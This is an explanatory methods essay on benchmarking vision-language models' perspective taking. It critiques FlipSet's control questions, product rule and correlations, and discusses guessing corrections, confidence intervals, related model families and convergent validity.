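Structural models also need many observations. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a case in which the control was strongly related to both the predictor and the outcome. Researchers needed about 200 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting an independent effect with a correlation of 0.2 if the control was perfectly reliable, 400 if its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 if it was 0.4. Even the 327 networks in *The 3D-PC* would be too few for a control with a reliability of 0.8, and many AI models are closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of people. For most benchmarks, adding control questions is more practical than adding models. However, more questions cannot fix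 a control that leaves out a shared demand, such as noticing the box.

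## Testing a composite skill against controls for its parts

Some skills combine several steps, and a model may fail because it can't do one of them. For example, to say what someone sitting opposite sees on a piece of paper, a model must realise that their view differs from the camera's, then work out how the writing looks from their side. Designers can give each step its own control question. A model that does well on every control but badly on the target may be able to do the steps separately but not together. To conclude this, researchers must first predict the target score from the control scores, which is easy to get wrong.

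### FlipSet's three questions

FlipSet, the benchmark in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, uses photographs of a white card with a short string of characters on it, such as "81". A toy monkey faces the card from the other side. Models answer three questions about the same pictures:

- The difference question is whether the monkey sees a different string from the one in the picture, yes or no.
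- The rotation question is what the string would be if someone rotated it by 180 degrees.
- The target question is what the monkey sees on the card.

The rotation and target questions have the same four options. For "81", these are "18" (correct), "81" (the camera's view), "78" (similar to the correct answer) and "87" (unrelated). The 28 strings range from single letters to mixtures of letters and digits such as "W819", which becomes "618M" upside down. Each string appears with its options in 12 different orders, so a model answers 336 target questions.

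The team gave the target question to 103 models, mostly open ones from before 2026, and all three questions to 24 of them. These 24 models averaged 90.4% on the difference question, 26.1% on rotation and 10.3% on the target. Guessing would give 50%, 25% and 25%.

The difference question is a weak control because "yes" is the right answer for every type of string that the paper lists. Thirteen of the 24 models scored 100% on it. Two of the thirteen were tiny versions of LLaVA-OneVision that scored only 8.3% on rotation, and they may answer "yes" to any such question. Adding strings that read the same upside down, such as "69" and "pod", would help show whether a model understands the monkey's view or habitually says "yes".

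The answer key also doesn't match the setup described in the paper. The card stands upright, with its front to the camera and its back to the monkey, so the monkey would see a blank sheet or, if the print showed through, a mirror image. The string would look rotated by 180 degrees, as the key assumes, only if the card lay flat between the two viewers. For "81" the answer is "18" either way. But a "d" looks like a "b" from behind and like a "p" upside down, and FlipSet accepts only "p". When the card showed a "q", one model reasoned that it would look like a "p" from the opposite side. That is correct for a mirror image, but FlipSet counts it as an error.

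Models chose the similar-looking mirror-image option in only 8.3% of their answers, so this error cannot explain most of the failures. However, the rotation question specifies what to do to the string, while in the target question the model must work that out, and no control tests this step.

### Scores below chance

The 103 models averaged 8.96% on the target question, and 91.3% of them scored below 25%. The best reached 33.9%. A model that could not read the card and guessed would score about 25%, so being unable to read the card does not by itself explain a score of 9%. Something must consistently lead a model that scores this low to a wrong option.

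On FlipSet, models gave the right answer 8.96% of the time, the camera's view 75.88%, the similar-looking option 8.29%, the unrelated one 5.30% and an invalid reply 1.57%. The paper also calls 75.88% a share of errors, but the percentages add up to 100 only when right answers are included, so it must be a share of all answers. The camera's view makes up 83% of the errors. The models must have read the card to pick "81" from four similar strings so often, so poor vision is not the main reason for their failures.

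Models' preferences for certain answer positions explain a small part of the results. The paper states that each type of answer appears equally often in each position, but its list of 12 orders puts the camera's view first in six and last in none. A model that always chose the first option would therefore give the camera's view half the time. It would also be right 25% of the time, because the correct answer does appear equally often in each position. Falcon and OmniLMM have exactly these percentages. They may have ignored the picture completely, and FlipSet would still count half their answers as egocentric. But such a preference cannot push a score below 25%.

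Current models also follow systematic wrong strategies, but an average score can hide them. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested models on true-or-false statements about computer-generated scenes, such as whether a cube would fit between two other objects. In half the statements, the sizes or positions in the flat picture suggest the wrong answer. GPT-5.5 scored below chance on the statements about fitting where the picture misleads. Across all five kinds of statement at medium difficulty, it scored 96.0% where the picture suggests the right answer and 61.0% where it misleads. Its average of 78.5% would not have revealed the strategy. In FlipSet, by contrast, the camera's view is never correct, so a model that relies on it scores below chance overall.

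A model can also give a systematic wrong answer because it interprets the question differently. In Zhang and colleagues' block scenes, models moved the block hidden from the director in 77.8% of trials. Guo and colleagues used their own scenes and replaced "Which number will you move?" with a question about which number the director wants the model to move. Six GPT models then chose the hidden block 12 to 76 percentage points less often. FlipSet's question, "What does the monkey see on the card?", may have a similar weakness, because a model could think it asks what is printed on the card. Asking how the writing looks from the monkey's side would test this.

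### The product rule

The FlipSet team predicts each model's target score by multiplying its scores on the two controls:

predicted target = difference score × rotation score

Multiplying a model's scores on the two control questions gives its predicted score on the target task. If a model recognises the monkey's different view in 90% of pictures and can rotate the string in half of them, it should do both in 45%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 1.000 on the difference question and 0.505 on rotation, which predicts a target score of 0.505, but it scored 0.339. InternVL2.5-38B scored 1.000 and 0.514 on the same controls and 0.310 on the target. Of the 24 models, 22 fell short of the prediction, typically by about half. The team concludes that the models have both abilities but cannot integrate them.

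Multiplying the scores assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. That assumption hardly affects the two examples, because a model with a perfect difference score can fail only on rotation. The larger problem is that the rule treats lucky guesses on the rotation question as successful rotations. If Qwen guesses at random whenever it cannot rotate the string, the usual correction for guessing gives:

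(0.505 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.34

By this estimate, Qwen can rotate the string in only 34% of pictures. When a model fails to rotate it, the model usually answers the target question with the camera's view, which is always wrong, so it is rarely right by luck. The predicted target score is therefore also 34%, almost exactly what Qwen scored. The same calculation predicts 35% for InternVL2.5-38B, which scored 31%.

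The table applies this correction, which the paper does not make, to the scores in the paper's figure for the 11 models that scored above 25% on rotation. All values are percentages, and the LLaVA row is an average of three versions.

| Model | Difference | Rotation | Product rule | Corrected prediction | Observed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.1 | 30.1 | 25.9 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.3 | 40.7 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 11.0 |
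| Gemma 3 27B | 86.1 | 53.5 | 46.1 | 32.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 95.6 | 36.0 | 34.4 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 100 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 100 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 100 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 82.6 | 51.4 | 42.5 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 34.0 | 33.9 |

The text reports a difference score of 100% for InternVL2.5-38B, but the figure shows 82.6%, and only the lower value fits the reported average of 90.4%. Across the 11 models, the product rule predicts an average target score of 34.7%. The corrected prediction is 17.2%, close to the actual average of 16.3%. Only Gemma 3 27B and InternVL2.5-26B score more than two points below the corrected prediction.

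This close agreement depends on assuming that models guess at random when they cannot rotate the string, and that they never get the target right by luck. The second assumption is not quite true. The three Qwen models together gave the camera's view in 54% of their target answers, the right answer in 17%, and other wrong answers in the remaining 29%. If some of those other wrong answers were guesses, some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, and the corrected predictions would be somewhat too low.

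The first assumption matters more, and it could be tested by checking which wrong options the model chose on the rotation question. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets about 50 of every 100 rotation questions wrong. If it guesses at random when it cannot rotate a string, it should choose each of the three wrong options about 16 or 17 times. If it instead repeats the string in the picture, nearly all 50 errors should fall on that option. In that case none of its correct answers are lucky guesses, so it can rotate half the strings and its target score is 17 points too low. If it guesses and repeats equally often, it can rotate 43% of them, and the shortfall is nine points. The paper does not break down the errors on the rotation question, so its data cannot be used to test the assumption.

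Random guessing certainly can't explain the results of the other 13 models, which scored below 25% on rotation, some as low as 6% or 8%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested nine open models on rotation alone and found signs that models repeat the input instead of rotating it. They showed the models 342 pictures of strings of one to five characters and asked what each would say upside down. Seven of the nine models read at least 89% of the strings correctly, whether upright or already rotated. But when the models saw only the original picture and had to predict the rotated string, none got more than 6.1% right. In one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal activity during prediction could come close to the activity produced by reading the rotated picture, but the final answer still leaned towards the original string.

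These models had to write the answer themselves, so they had little chance of guessing it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which took both tests, got 24.1% of FlipSet's four-option rotation questions right and 0.3% of the open questions. The tests use different strings and answer formats, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that little of the model's FlipSet score comes from an ability to rotate strings.

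Elimination could also raise rotation scores. The wording of the rotation question implies that the string changes, so a model can rule out the original without rotating anything. If it can also rule out the unrelated option, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the remaining two. The three best rotation scores, 50.5%, 51.4% and 53.5%, are all close to that. Gemma 3 27B has the clearest shortfall, with a target score 25 points below the corrected prediction. This could mean that it can rotate strings but fails to do so for the monkey, or that it only eliminates options and has no rotation skill to integrate. If it only eliminates options, most of its rotation errors would be choices of the similar-looking option.

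The same problem could arise in the Rotating Figure Task from *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. When one question required both how a symbol looks to the person and which side of them it is on, all models fell to chance or to the floor as the two viewpoints moved apart. In an invented example, a model scores 60% on appearance and 80% on left or right, but 30% on the combined question. Multiplying the two separate scores predicts 48%, which is 18 points above the combined score and suggests that the model fails to combine the two steps. However, left-or-right questions have two options, so correcting for guessing lowers the 80% to 60%. The prediction then drops to 36%, which is 6 points above the combined score, even before any correction to the appearance score.

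### What the correlations support

The FlipSet team also calculated how closely the scores of the 24 models rise and fall together.

| Pair of questions | Correlation (r) | The team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference and target | 0.010 | independent processes |
| Difference and rotation | −0.116 | independent processes |
| Rotation and target | 0.746 | rotation is necessary for the target |

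The two weak correlations are poor evidence of independence. Seventeen of the 24 models scored above 95% on the difference question, which left little variation among them to correlate with other scores. A model may also score high on that question by always answering "yes". And with only 24 models, the confidence intervals are wide.

The strong correlation is still 0.65 without the two best models, so it does not depend only on them. But it does not show that rotation is necessary, because general competence could raise both scores. In the InternVL2.5 family, the rotation score rises from 12.3% for the 1B model to 51.4% for the 38B model, and the target score from 2.7% to 31.0%, but larger models are also better at many other things. The two questions also share four options, including the string shown in the picture. A model that tends to repeat that string will score low on both questions,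 whether or not it can rotate the string.

If rotation is necessary, a model should get the target question right only for strings that it can rotate, apart from lucky guesses. A correlation across models does not test this, but researchers could check it by comparing each model's answers to the two questions string by string. A better test would be to train a model on rotation alone and see whether its target score rises.

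A model can answer the rotation question correctly without mental rotation. OpenFlamingo-9B converted the card "nod" letter by letter, changing "n" to "u", keeping "o" and changing "d" to "p". It answered "uop" instead of "pou" because it did not reverse the order, but a model that did would get the right answer by looking up letters. FlipSet uses only 180-degree turns, which require only a short list of letter substitutions. The Rotating Figure Task includes intermediate angles, and o3 and o4-mini did worse at those than when the person faced the opposite way.

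### Supplying a part instead of testing it

Researchers can avoid the product rule by giving the model the result of one step and asking it to do the rest. Dan did this with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. To judge whether a cube fits through a gap, a model must work out the layout of the scene from the picture and then compare the two widths. When Dan replaced the picture with the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation, the three models answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly. They could do the comparison, so most of their errors with the picture came from working out the layout.

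A top-down map also helped. Dan measures how far a model follows the flat picture by subtracting its accuracy on statements where the picture misleads from its accuracy on the others. This gap was 21.3 points for Claude, 35.0 for GPT-5.5 and 24.7 for Gemini with the ordinary pictures, and fell to between 4.0 and 5.3 points with the maps.

This method works only if the replacement contains enough information to answer the question. To check this, Dan ran a simple program for each text version that applied the benchmark's definitions to exactly the text the model received. If the program could find the answer and the model could not, missing information did not cause the model's failure.

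In FlipSet, researchers could add a sentence to the target question saying that the writing looks upside down to the monkey. If a model's target score then rose to its rotation score, the model could rotate the string but had failed to infer from the monkey's position that rotation was needed. If the score stayed well below, the model would have trouble using rotation in this setting even when told that it applies. Since the target and rotation questions have the same four options, lucky guesses would distort this comparison less than they distort the product rule. Researchers would still need to check the errors, because the added sentence might also lead a model to rule out the camera's view and guess among the other three options.

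## What a weak correlation between control and target scores means

Models that do well on one test of visual reasoning usually do well on others. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.97 between models' scores on ten categories of such questions, as general competence would produce. A correlation near zero between a control and a target is therefore unusual. The FlipSet team found a correlation of 0.010 and concluded that the two questions involve independent processes.

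A weak correlation may mean that the target skill is independent of general competence, but it can have other causes. Researchers may have tested too few models, or differences between families of related models may cancel out. The scores may be noisy, or bunched near the top or bottom of the scale. Many models may also share a wrong strategy on the target questions. Researchers can check for each of these before they conclude anything about skills.

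### Too few models

The margin of error of a correlation depends on the number of models, n. Researchers usually calculate it by converting r to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 / √(n − 3) on either side of z, which is 0.428 for FlipSet's 24 models. The correlation of 0.746 between rotation and the target becomes z = 0.964, with an interval from 0.536 to 1.392, which converts back to correlations of 0.49 to 0.88. For r = 0.010, the interval is −0.40 to 0.41 as correlations, so the FlipSet data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4, close to the weakest in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*.

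The confidence interval for a correlation near zero is about ±0.2 with 97 models and ±0.1 with 385. Few benchmarks test that many. Zhang and colleagues compared nine models' results on their block scenes with results on a test of attributing intentions to moving triangles. They found a rank correlation of −0.19 and rightly call the comparison underpowered, since the interval runs from roughly −0.76 to 0.54. *DatBench* (2026) reports the same correlation between mathematics and spatial reasoning across 26 models. It interprets this and other negative correlations as signs of a conflict in training between reasoning and perception. With 26 models, the interval runs from −0.54 to 0.21, so this correlation does little to support that interpretation.

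With few models, a single extreme one can also determine the result. *Visual Room 2.0* (2025) compares ten models' average scores on perception and cognition, which are similar to control and target scores. The ordinary correlation is 0.81, but the correlation between the models' ranks is only 0.15. The paper concludes that models with more overall capacity do better on both, although their ranking is unstable. One or two outliers would produce the same pattern. Suppose nine models have unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 2 points on each task, and a tenth scores 13 points below their average on both. The ordinary correlation is then 0.81 and the rank correlation about 0.27. Plotting the scores and recalculating the ordinary correlation without each model in turn would show whether an outlier had produced the result.

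### Related models

The formula for the interval assumes that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data and components, so their scores tend to be similar. If FlipSet's 24 models provided only as much evidence as 12 independent ones, the intervals would widen, running from −0.57 to 0.58 for r = 0.010 and from 0.30 to 0.92 for r = 0.746.

Differences between families can also hide a strong relationship within them. In this invented example, each family has a small, a medium and a large model:

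| | Control scores | Target scores |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 75, 84, 93 | 55, 60, 65 |
| Family B | 63, 72, 81 | 65, 70, 75 |

Within each family, the correlation is 1. Across all six models it is exactly 0, because family A does better on the control and family B on the target. FlipSet's two controls show a similar contrast. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, the LLaVA-OneVision models average 98.4% on the difference question and 21.8% on rotation, while the Gemma models average 62.5% and 41.4%. This helps explain the slightly negative correlation between the controls, which the team took as a further sign of independence.

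To find such effects, researchers can subtract each family's average from its models' scores and correlate what remains, or they can leave out one family at a time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses the second method to check correlations between models' questionnaire answers and ratings of their behaviour. Its 25 models come from 17 families. For verbosity, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, depending on which family was left out. None of the paper's correlations of 0.20 or more changed sign, so it concludes that no single family drives the results. This criterion is lenient, because correlations of 0.20 and 0.47 would support quite different conclusions. Leaving out one family also doesn't widen the confidence interval to account for related models among those that remain. Resampling whole families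 at random, instead of single models, would widen it.

### Noise and scores near the ceiling

Measurement noise weakens correlations by a known amount, which Hedge and colleagues take from Spearman's work of the early 1900s:

observed r = true r × √(control reliability × target reliability)

Suppose a control has 100 questions, and models' true scores on it average 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance from real differences is 4. Random error adds 95 × 5 / 100 = 4.75, so the control's reliability is 4 / 8.75, or about 0.46. If the target's reliability is 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.8 × √(0.46 × 0.9), or about 0.51.

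Noise alone is unlikely to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to an observed 0.01, because the scores' reliabilities would have to be close to zero. But noise adds to the uncertainty from having few models. If FlipSet's two scores were as noisy as those in the example, the upper end of its interval, 0.41, would correspond to a true correlation of 0.64.

The noise is severe in this example because the control is near its ceiling. Chance alone would spread the scores of equally good models by 2.2 points, which is more than the real differences. Readers can check for this problem from the published scores alone by comparing the observed spread with the spread expected from chance. If the observed spread isn't clearly larger, the differences in control scores are almost all noise, so they will correlate weakly with the target scores. The same check works for a target near its floor.

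With 1,000 questions, the control's reliability would rise to 0.89 and the observed correlation to 0.72. A harder control could do nearly as well with the original 100 questions. If models averaged 80% on it with a true spread of 8 points, its reliability would be 0.8 and the observed correlation 0.68. But the harder questions would still have to test the demands that the control shares with the target.

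Psychologists have tried both remedies. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned tasks such as the Stroop task to increase the interference people must overcome. In some trials, for instance, people had to respond a second time, using the information they had just ignored. Some versions gave reliable scores in under 100 trials. The paper estimates that standard tasks need 420 trials to reach a reliability of 0.8. That estimate seems too low, because the formula squares the reliability, which doesn't match the paper's own definition of it. By that definition, 420 trials give a reliability of 0.64, and 0.8 takes about 950.

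Testing a narrow range of models weakens the correlation, much as a ceiling does, even without noise. If the control and target scores correlate at 0.8 among all models, and researchers test only a subset whose control scores have a quarter of the standard deviation, the correlation falls to about 0.32. This assumes a linear relationship with the same scatter at every control score. *DatBench* tested only models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, which may have lowered its correlations.

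Researchers can reverse Spearman's formula to estimate what the correlation would be without measurement noise. In the data of Hedge and colleagues, two tests of holding back a response correlated at 0.52, or 0.90 after correction. But the correction can mislead because it enlarges the margin of error along with the correlation. The delays on the flanker and Stroop tasks correlated at 0.14, or 0.25 after correction. Hedge and colleagues mark 0.25 as a value that would be statistically significant in 100 people, but warn that these estimates are not meant for inference. Correcting both ends of the original confidence interval gives about −0.10 to 0.58, which still includes zero.

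### A wrong strategy that many models share

A weak correlation can also arise when the target depends entirely on what the control measures. Suppose four models answer four-option questions. On the target questions, the first three give the camera's view, which is always wrong, whenever they can see the picture properly, and guess when they can't. The fourth model sees every picture properly and works out the doll's view in 40% of them, but gives the camera's view in the rest.

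| Model | Pictures seen properly | Control | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Among the first three models, those with better vision have lower target scores because they have fewer chances for a lucky guess. The fourth model's success offsets this trend, so the correlation across all four is 0.05. A researcher might conclude that perspective taking does not depend on vision, even though the fourth model had to see the pictures to answer correctly.

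Scores below chance are a warning sign, as are errors that mostly fall on one option. A stronger check is to add questions on which the suspected strategy gives the right answer. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) pairs 45 of its questions with altered versions that have the same wording but the opposite answer. The paper credits a model with the knowledge if the model gets both right, and classes it as using a shortcut if it gets only the original right. A model that gets only the altered version right receives no credit, because its usual mistake may give the correct answer there. In the doll example, designers could add pictures in which the doll and the camera see the same thing. A model that always reports the camera's view would do well on those and fail the rest.

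### The diagnostics applied to the conservation study

Luo and colleagues publish scores for each of their 112 models on videos where the amount stays the same and on videos where it changes. The correlation between the two scores is −0.51. Both sets of videos require the same skill, so the correlation should have been positive.

Sample size does not explain the correlation, since its interval for 112 independent models is −0.64 to −0.36. Noise and a lack of spread do not explain it either, because the scores have standard deviations of about 21 and 12 points, while the random error from using only 192 videos per set is at most 4 points.

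However, the models are far from independent, since 61 of the 112 belong to the InternVL family. The correlation is −0.70 within that family and −0.25 among the other 51 models, with an interval of −0.49 to 0.03 for the latter. The negative relationship that the paper attributes to current models in general is therefore much clearer in one family than in the rest.

A shared default answer explains the InternVL result well. Consider a model that ignores the frames, answers "same" in a share s of cases and splits its remaining answers evenly between the other two options. Its expected scores are:

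amount stays the same = s

amount changes = (1 − s) / 2

If models differed only in s, scores on the second set would fall by half a point for each extra point on the first. The best-fitting line for the InternVL models falls by 0.48 points, close to the expected 0.5, while the line for the other models falls by only 0.12.

The strongest models' scores do not fit the formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 points more on the second set than the formula predicts from its score on the first. For the small model InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, the difference is less than one point. This difference between actual and predicted scores is more informative about a model's use of the video than either score or the correlation.

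Results on model size are consistent with this. Size explains 2% of the variance in scores on questions where the amount stays the same and 24% on questions where it changes. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger bias towards answering "different". Another explanation is that larger models use the frames more, which would also raise their scores where the amount changes.

### What a weak correlation does to adjusted scores

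Regressing target scores on control scores removes only the variance that the control scores predict, which is a fraction r² of the total. At r = 0.3 this is 9%, and the residuals still correlate at 0.95 with the original target scores. At r = 0.010 it is 0.01%. A ranking by residuals is then almost the same as a ranking by raw target scores, and describing it as "adjusted for perception" would be misleading.

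Subtraction is worse, because it assumes a relationship that isn't there. The difference score, target minus control, varies less than the target alone only if:

r > control's standard deviation / (2 × target's standard deviation)

Subtracting the control scores from the target scores adds more variation than it removes if the correlation between them, r, is too weak. If the control scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the target scores 10, r must exceed 0.2 for subtraction to reduce variation. If the standard deviations are equal, r must exceed 0.5. The table shows what happens when the standard deviations are equal.

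| Correlation r | Target variance removed by regression | Variance of the difference, as a share of the target's | Correlation of the difference with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200% | −0.71 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 150% | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% | −0.50 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 40% | −0.32 |

At r = 0, the difference score has twice the variance of the target score, and half of that variance comes from the control. The difference score correlates at −0.71 with the control score, so models that do worse on the control tend to rank higher. If two models both score 60 on the target but score 95 and 65 on the control, their difference scores are −35 and −5. The model with weaker visual perception therefore appears to be 30 points better at perspective taking.

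The right response to a weak correlation depends on its cause. If the control is noisy, adding control questions improves the adjustment. If the skills are independent, the raw target score is the better measure because there is nothing to adjust for. If a shared wrong strategy is responsible, neither formula helps, because the target scores mostly measure how often models use that strategy.

### Ranking models and explaining one model's failure

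A weak correlation undermines using the control to adjust scores or rank models, but it does not affect the argument that a particular model failed for some reason other than poor perception, because that argument depends only on that model's own scores.

For the model that scored 95 on the depth question and 55 on the doll question, failures on the control can explain at most 5 of the 45 target errors. The model's true control score could be as low as about 89% because of chance, but the 11 errors this implies would still leave most of the 45 unexplained. These figures don't depend on how strongly control and target scores correlate across other models.

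The argument can therefore work with very few models. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* tested four in its Rotating Figure Task. With four models, a correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of −0.96 to 0.96, which is too wide to support any conclusion. But GPT-4o's control scores are good evidence that misreading directions caused only a minority of its errors. *Beyond Recognition* likewise compares answers about the same scenes and finds that a model that detects which way a figure faces may still fail to take its perspective. The paper calls this a partial dissociation and limits the claim to its own setting.

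If 20 models all score near the ceiling on the control, say between 97 and 99, its correlation with the target is nearly meaningless and adjusting for it is pointless. But this is also when the control is most useful for explaining failures on the target, because every model can meet the demands the control tests.

This holds only if the high control score reflects understanding. If models can pass the control by always answering "yes", as they can with FlipSet's difference question, a high score isn't evidence that they understood anything. The same flaw weakens the correlation and undermines the explanation of individual failures. Noise, small numbers of models and opposing model families are less serious problems here if each model answered enough control questions.

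Luo and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate substantially with scores on nine other benchmarks, and conclude that it reflects a general factor of physical understanding. They also attribute models' failures specifically to reasoning about transformations. Both claims can be true, since models may rank by general competence while each fails for a specific reason. But the correlations support only the first claim. The second would need controls showing that a given model could see the coins, the straws and the water levels.

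### When a weak correlation is evidence of a separate skill

Some researchers instead treat weak correlations as evidence that abilities are separate. *SpatialTree* (2025), which sorts spatial abilities into levels from basic to complex, finds that scores correlate strongly among the complex abilities and weakly among the most basic. It concludes that the basic abilities are largely independent, while complex tasks such as route planning rely on overlapping skills. The FlipSet team reasoned the same way about its controls.

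General competence raises scores on most tests at once, so if target scores correlate only weakly with control scores, the target is probably measuring something else. Benchmark designers usually want this, because a new benchmark that ranks models in the same order as the old ones adds little.

Scores that reflect arbitrary habits would also be unrelated to general competence. A model's tendency to answer "same" or to repeat the string on a card can be stable enough to give a highly reliable score. Good reliability therefore rules out noise but does not show that the target measures a skill.

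The conclusion is reasonable once other causes have been ruled out. Suppose 200 models from many unrelated families each take a control and a target with reliabilities of 0.9, scores on both are well spread out, and errors on the target do not follow a common pattern. If the observed correlation is 0.10, it becomes 0.11 when corrected for unreliability, with an interval of about −0.04 to 0.26. That would be strong evidence that what separates good from bad models on the target differs from what separates them on the control. FlipSet falls well short of these conditions, with only 24 models, many of them related and most near the ceiling on the difference question.

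Even then, the correlation only reflects differences between models, and two tasks can share a process on which models hardly differ. If every model sees the mugs equally well, seeing cannot produce a correlation, even though every model needs it to answer the doll question. Hedge and colleagues describe a similar case in people. Times on the stop-signal task were unrelated to delays on the Stroop task (r = −0.06), which suggested separate abilities. But in earlier experiments that combined the two tasks, people took longer to stop a response when a word conflicted with its ink colour, so the tasks seem to share a mechanism that the correlation did not show.

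For the same reason, Kucina and colleagues argue that how strongly such tasks correlate does not settle whether the tasks are valid measures. They give more weight to experiments that change one demand of a task and test whether the score changes with it. With AI models, such experiments include blurring the pictures or training a model on only one of the tasks. *SpatialTree* uses its correlations as a coarse guide for choosing basic abilities to study in training and prompting experiments. Those experiments can show whether one ability depends on another, even when the correlation between them is weak.

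## Using several controls and several tests of the same skill

A model's scores on one target task and one control can show that it lacks something only the target requires, but not what it lacks. Designers can narrow down the cause by checking whether the same models fail other tests of perspective taking, and by adding controls that each test one other possible cause, such as overlooking boxes.

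### Agreement between different tests

Convergent evidence for a skill is agreement between scores on tests that measure it in different ways. Discriminant evidence is that those scores agree more with each other than with scores on tests of other skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses mathematics as an example. If scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on history trivia, there is little reason to think models have a separate mathematical ability.

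In this invented example, many models take two tests of perspective taking and two of counting. Each skill has one multiple-choice test and one with written answers. The table shows the correlations between test scores across models.

| | Perspective, written | Counting, multiple choice | Counting, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Perspective, written | | 0.30 | 0.45 |
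| Counting, multiple choice | | | 0.70 |

Tests that differ in both skill and format still correlate at 0.30, which reflects general competence. The correlation rises to 0.45 when tests share only a format and to 0.70 when they share only a skill, so these tests mostly measure the skills they are named after. If those two values were swapped, the tests would mainly measure how well models handle each format.

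A designer who used only multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.45 and might attribute all of it to general competence, although a third of it comes from the format. FlipSet has this problem because it uses only one format, so it can't show how much of the correlation between its rotation and target questions comes from their shared answer options.

The choice of the other skill also matters. Counting has little to do with viewpoints, so it is easy to distinguish from perspective-taking. If the perspective tests also correlated at 0.70 with tests of mental rotation, they would probably be measuring general spatial reasoning.

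This kind of evidence requires many models. If researchers estimated correlations of 0.70 and 0.45 from separate sets of models, they would need about 110 independent models in each set to have an 80% chance of telling the two correlations apart.

### The Director Task and the animated triangles

Zhang and colleagues gave the nine models that took their Director Task a second test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know or intend. It uses twelve silent films of two moving triangles, each about 20 seconds long. In four films, one triangle seems to persuade, mock or deceive the other; in four, one chases or follows the other; and in four, both drift at random. The models saw each film as a grid of 16 numbered stills and described what happened. Three other AI models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles and from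 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the film.

On the four films with mental interaction, the models averaged 2.31 for intention and 0.94 for fit. Published averages are 4.3 and 1.7 for adults without autism, and 2.9 and 0.5 for autistic adults. Zhang and colleagues treated each model's two scores as coordinates and found that all nine models were closer to the average for autistic adults.

The Director Task comparison between models and people uses a difference score, which is the percentage of scenes in which a model or person correctly listed the blocks the director could see, minus the percentage in which they moved the right block. The score is about 44 points for typical adults and 34 for autistic adults. The table shows four of the nine models.

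| Model | Visible blocks right, of 12 | Move right, of 12 | Gap | Triangles: distance to typical adults | Triangles: distance to autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 83 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 58 | 3.64 | 1.93 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 42 | 2.56 | 1.18 |

By this measure, eight models were closest to typical adults on the Director Task. Gemini 3.0 Pro was closest to autistic adults on both tests. No model was closest to typical adults on both tests. The paper concludes that models' theory of mind depends on the task.

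That finding provides little evidence about how the two tests relate, because all nine models were nearer to autistic adults on the triangles, so it would have held however they performed on the Director Task. The Director labels are also misleading. Of the eight models labelled closest to typical adults, seven never moved the right block and the other did so once. The model with a perfect score is labelled less typical because it has no gap, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an artefact. Kimi K2.6 comes closest to the typical gap only because it also failed most of the control questions.

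On the triangles, the group nearest to a model can still be far from it. Grok 4.3 is 1.93 from the autistic adults, while the two human groups are 1.84 apart. The models' average intention score is lower than either group's, so the models are nearer to the lower-scoring group largely because they scored low.

The paper's weak rank correlation between the two tests is no more informative, partly because it uses the same gap. Each model could instead be scored on its number of right moves after the visibility question, although asking that question changes what many models choose. The published counts then give a rank correlation of about 0.50 between this score and closeness to typical adults on the triangles, but with nine models the interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.87.

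Even a reliable correlation near zero would not settle whether the models lack a common skill. Zhang and colleagues describe theory of mind as a set of abilities that are separable in people, and the two tests measure different ones. A person who is good at working out what someone can see may be poor at reading intentions from movement. The tests could provide convergent evidence about perspective taking only if both measured it.

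The triangle test may also measure something else in models. It is meant to measure what viewers infer from motion, but the models' scores depend little on the order of events. When four of the models saw the stills in reverse order, their average intention score on the mental-interaction films fell only from 2.65 to 2.56. With a single still, it was 1.96.

Numbering the stills also affected the results. With numbers, five models attributed the most intention to the mental-interaction films, less to the chases and the least to random movement, but no model did so without them. The gap between models and people may therefore partly reflect difficulty in reading a grid of stills.

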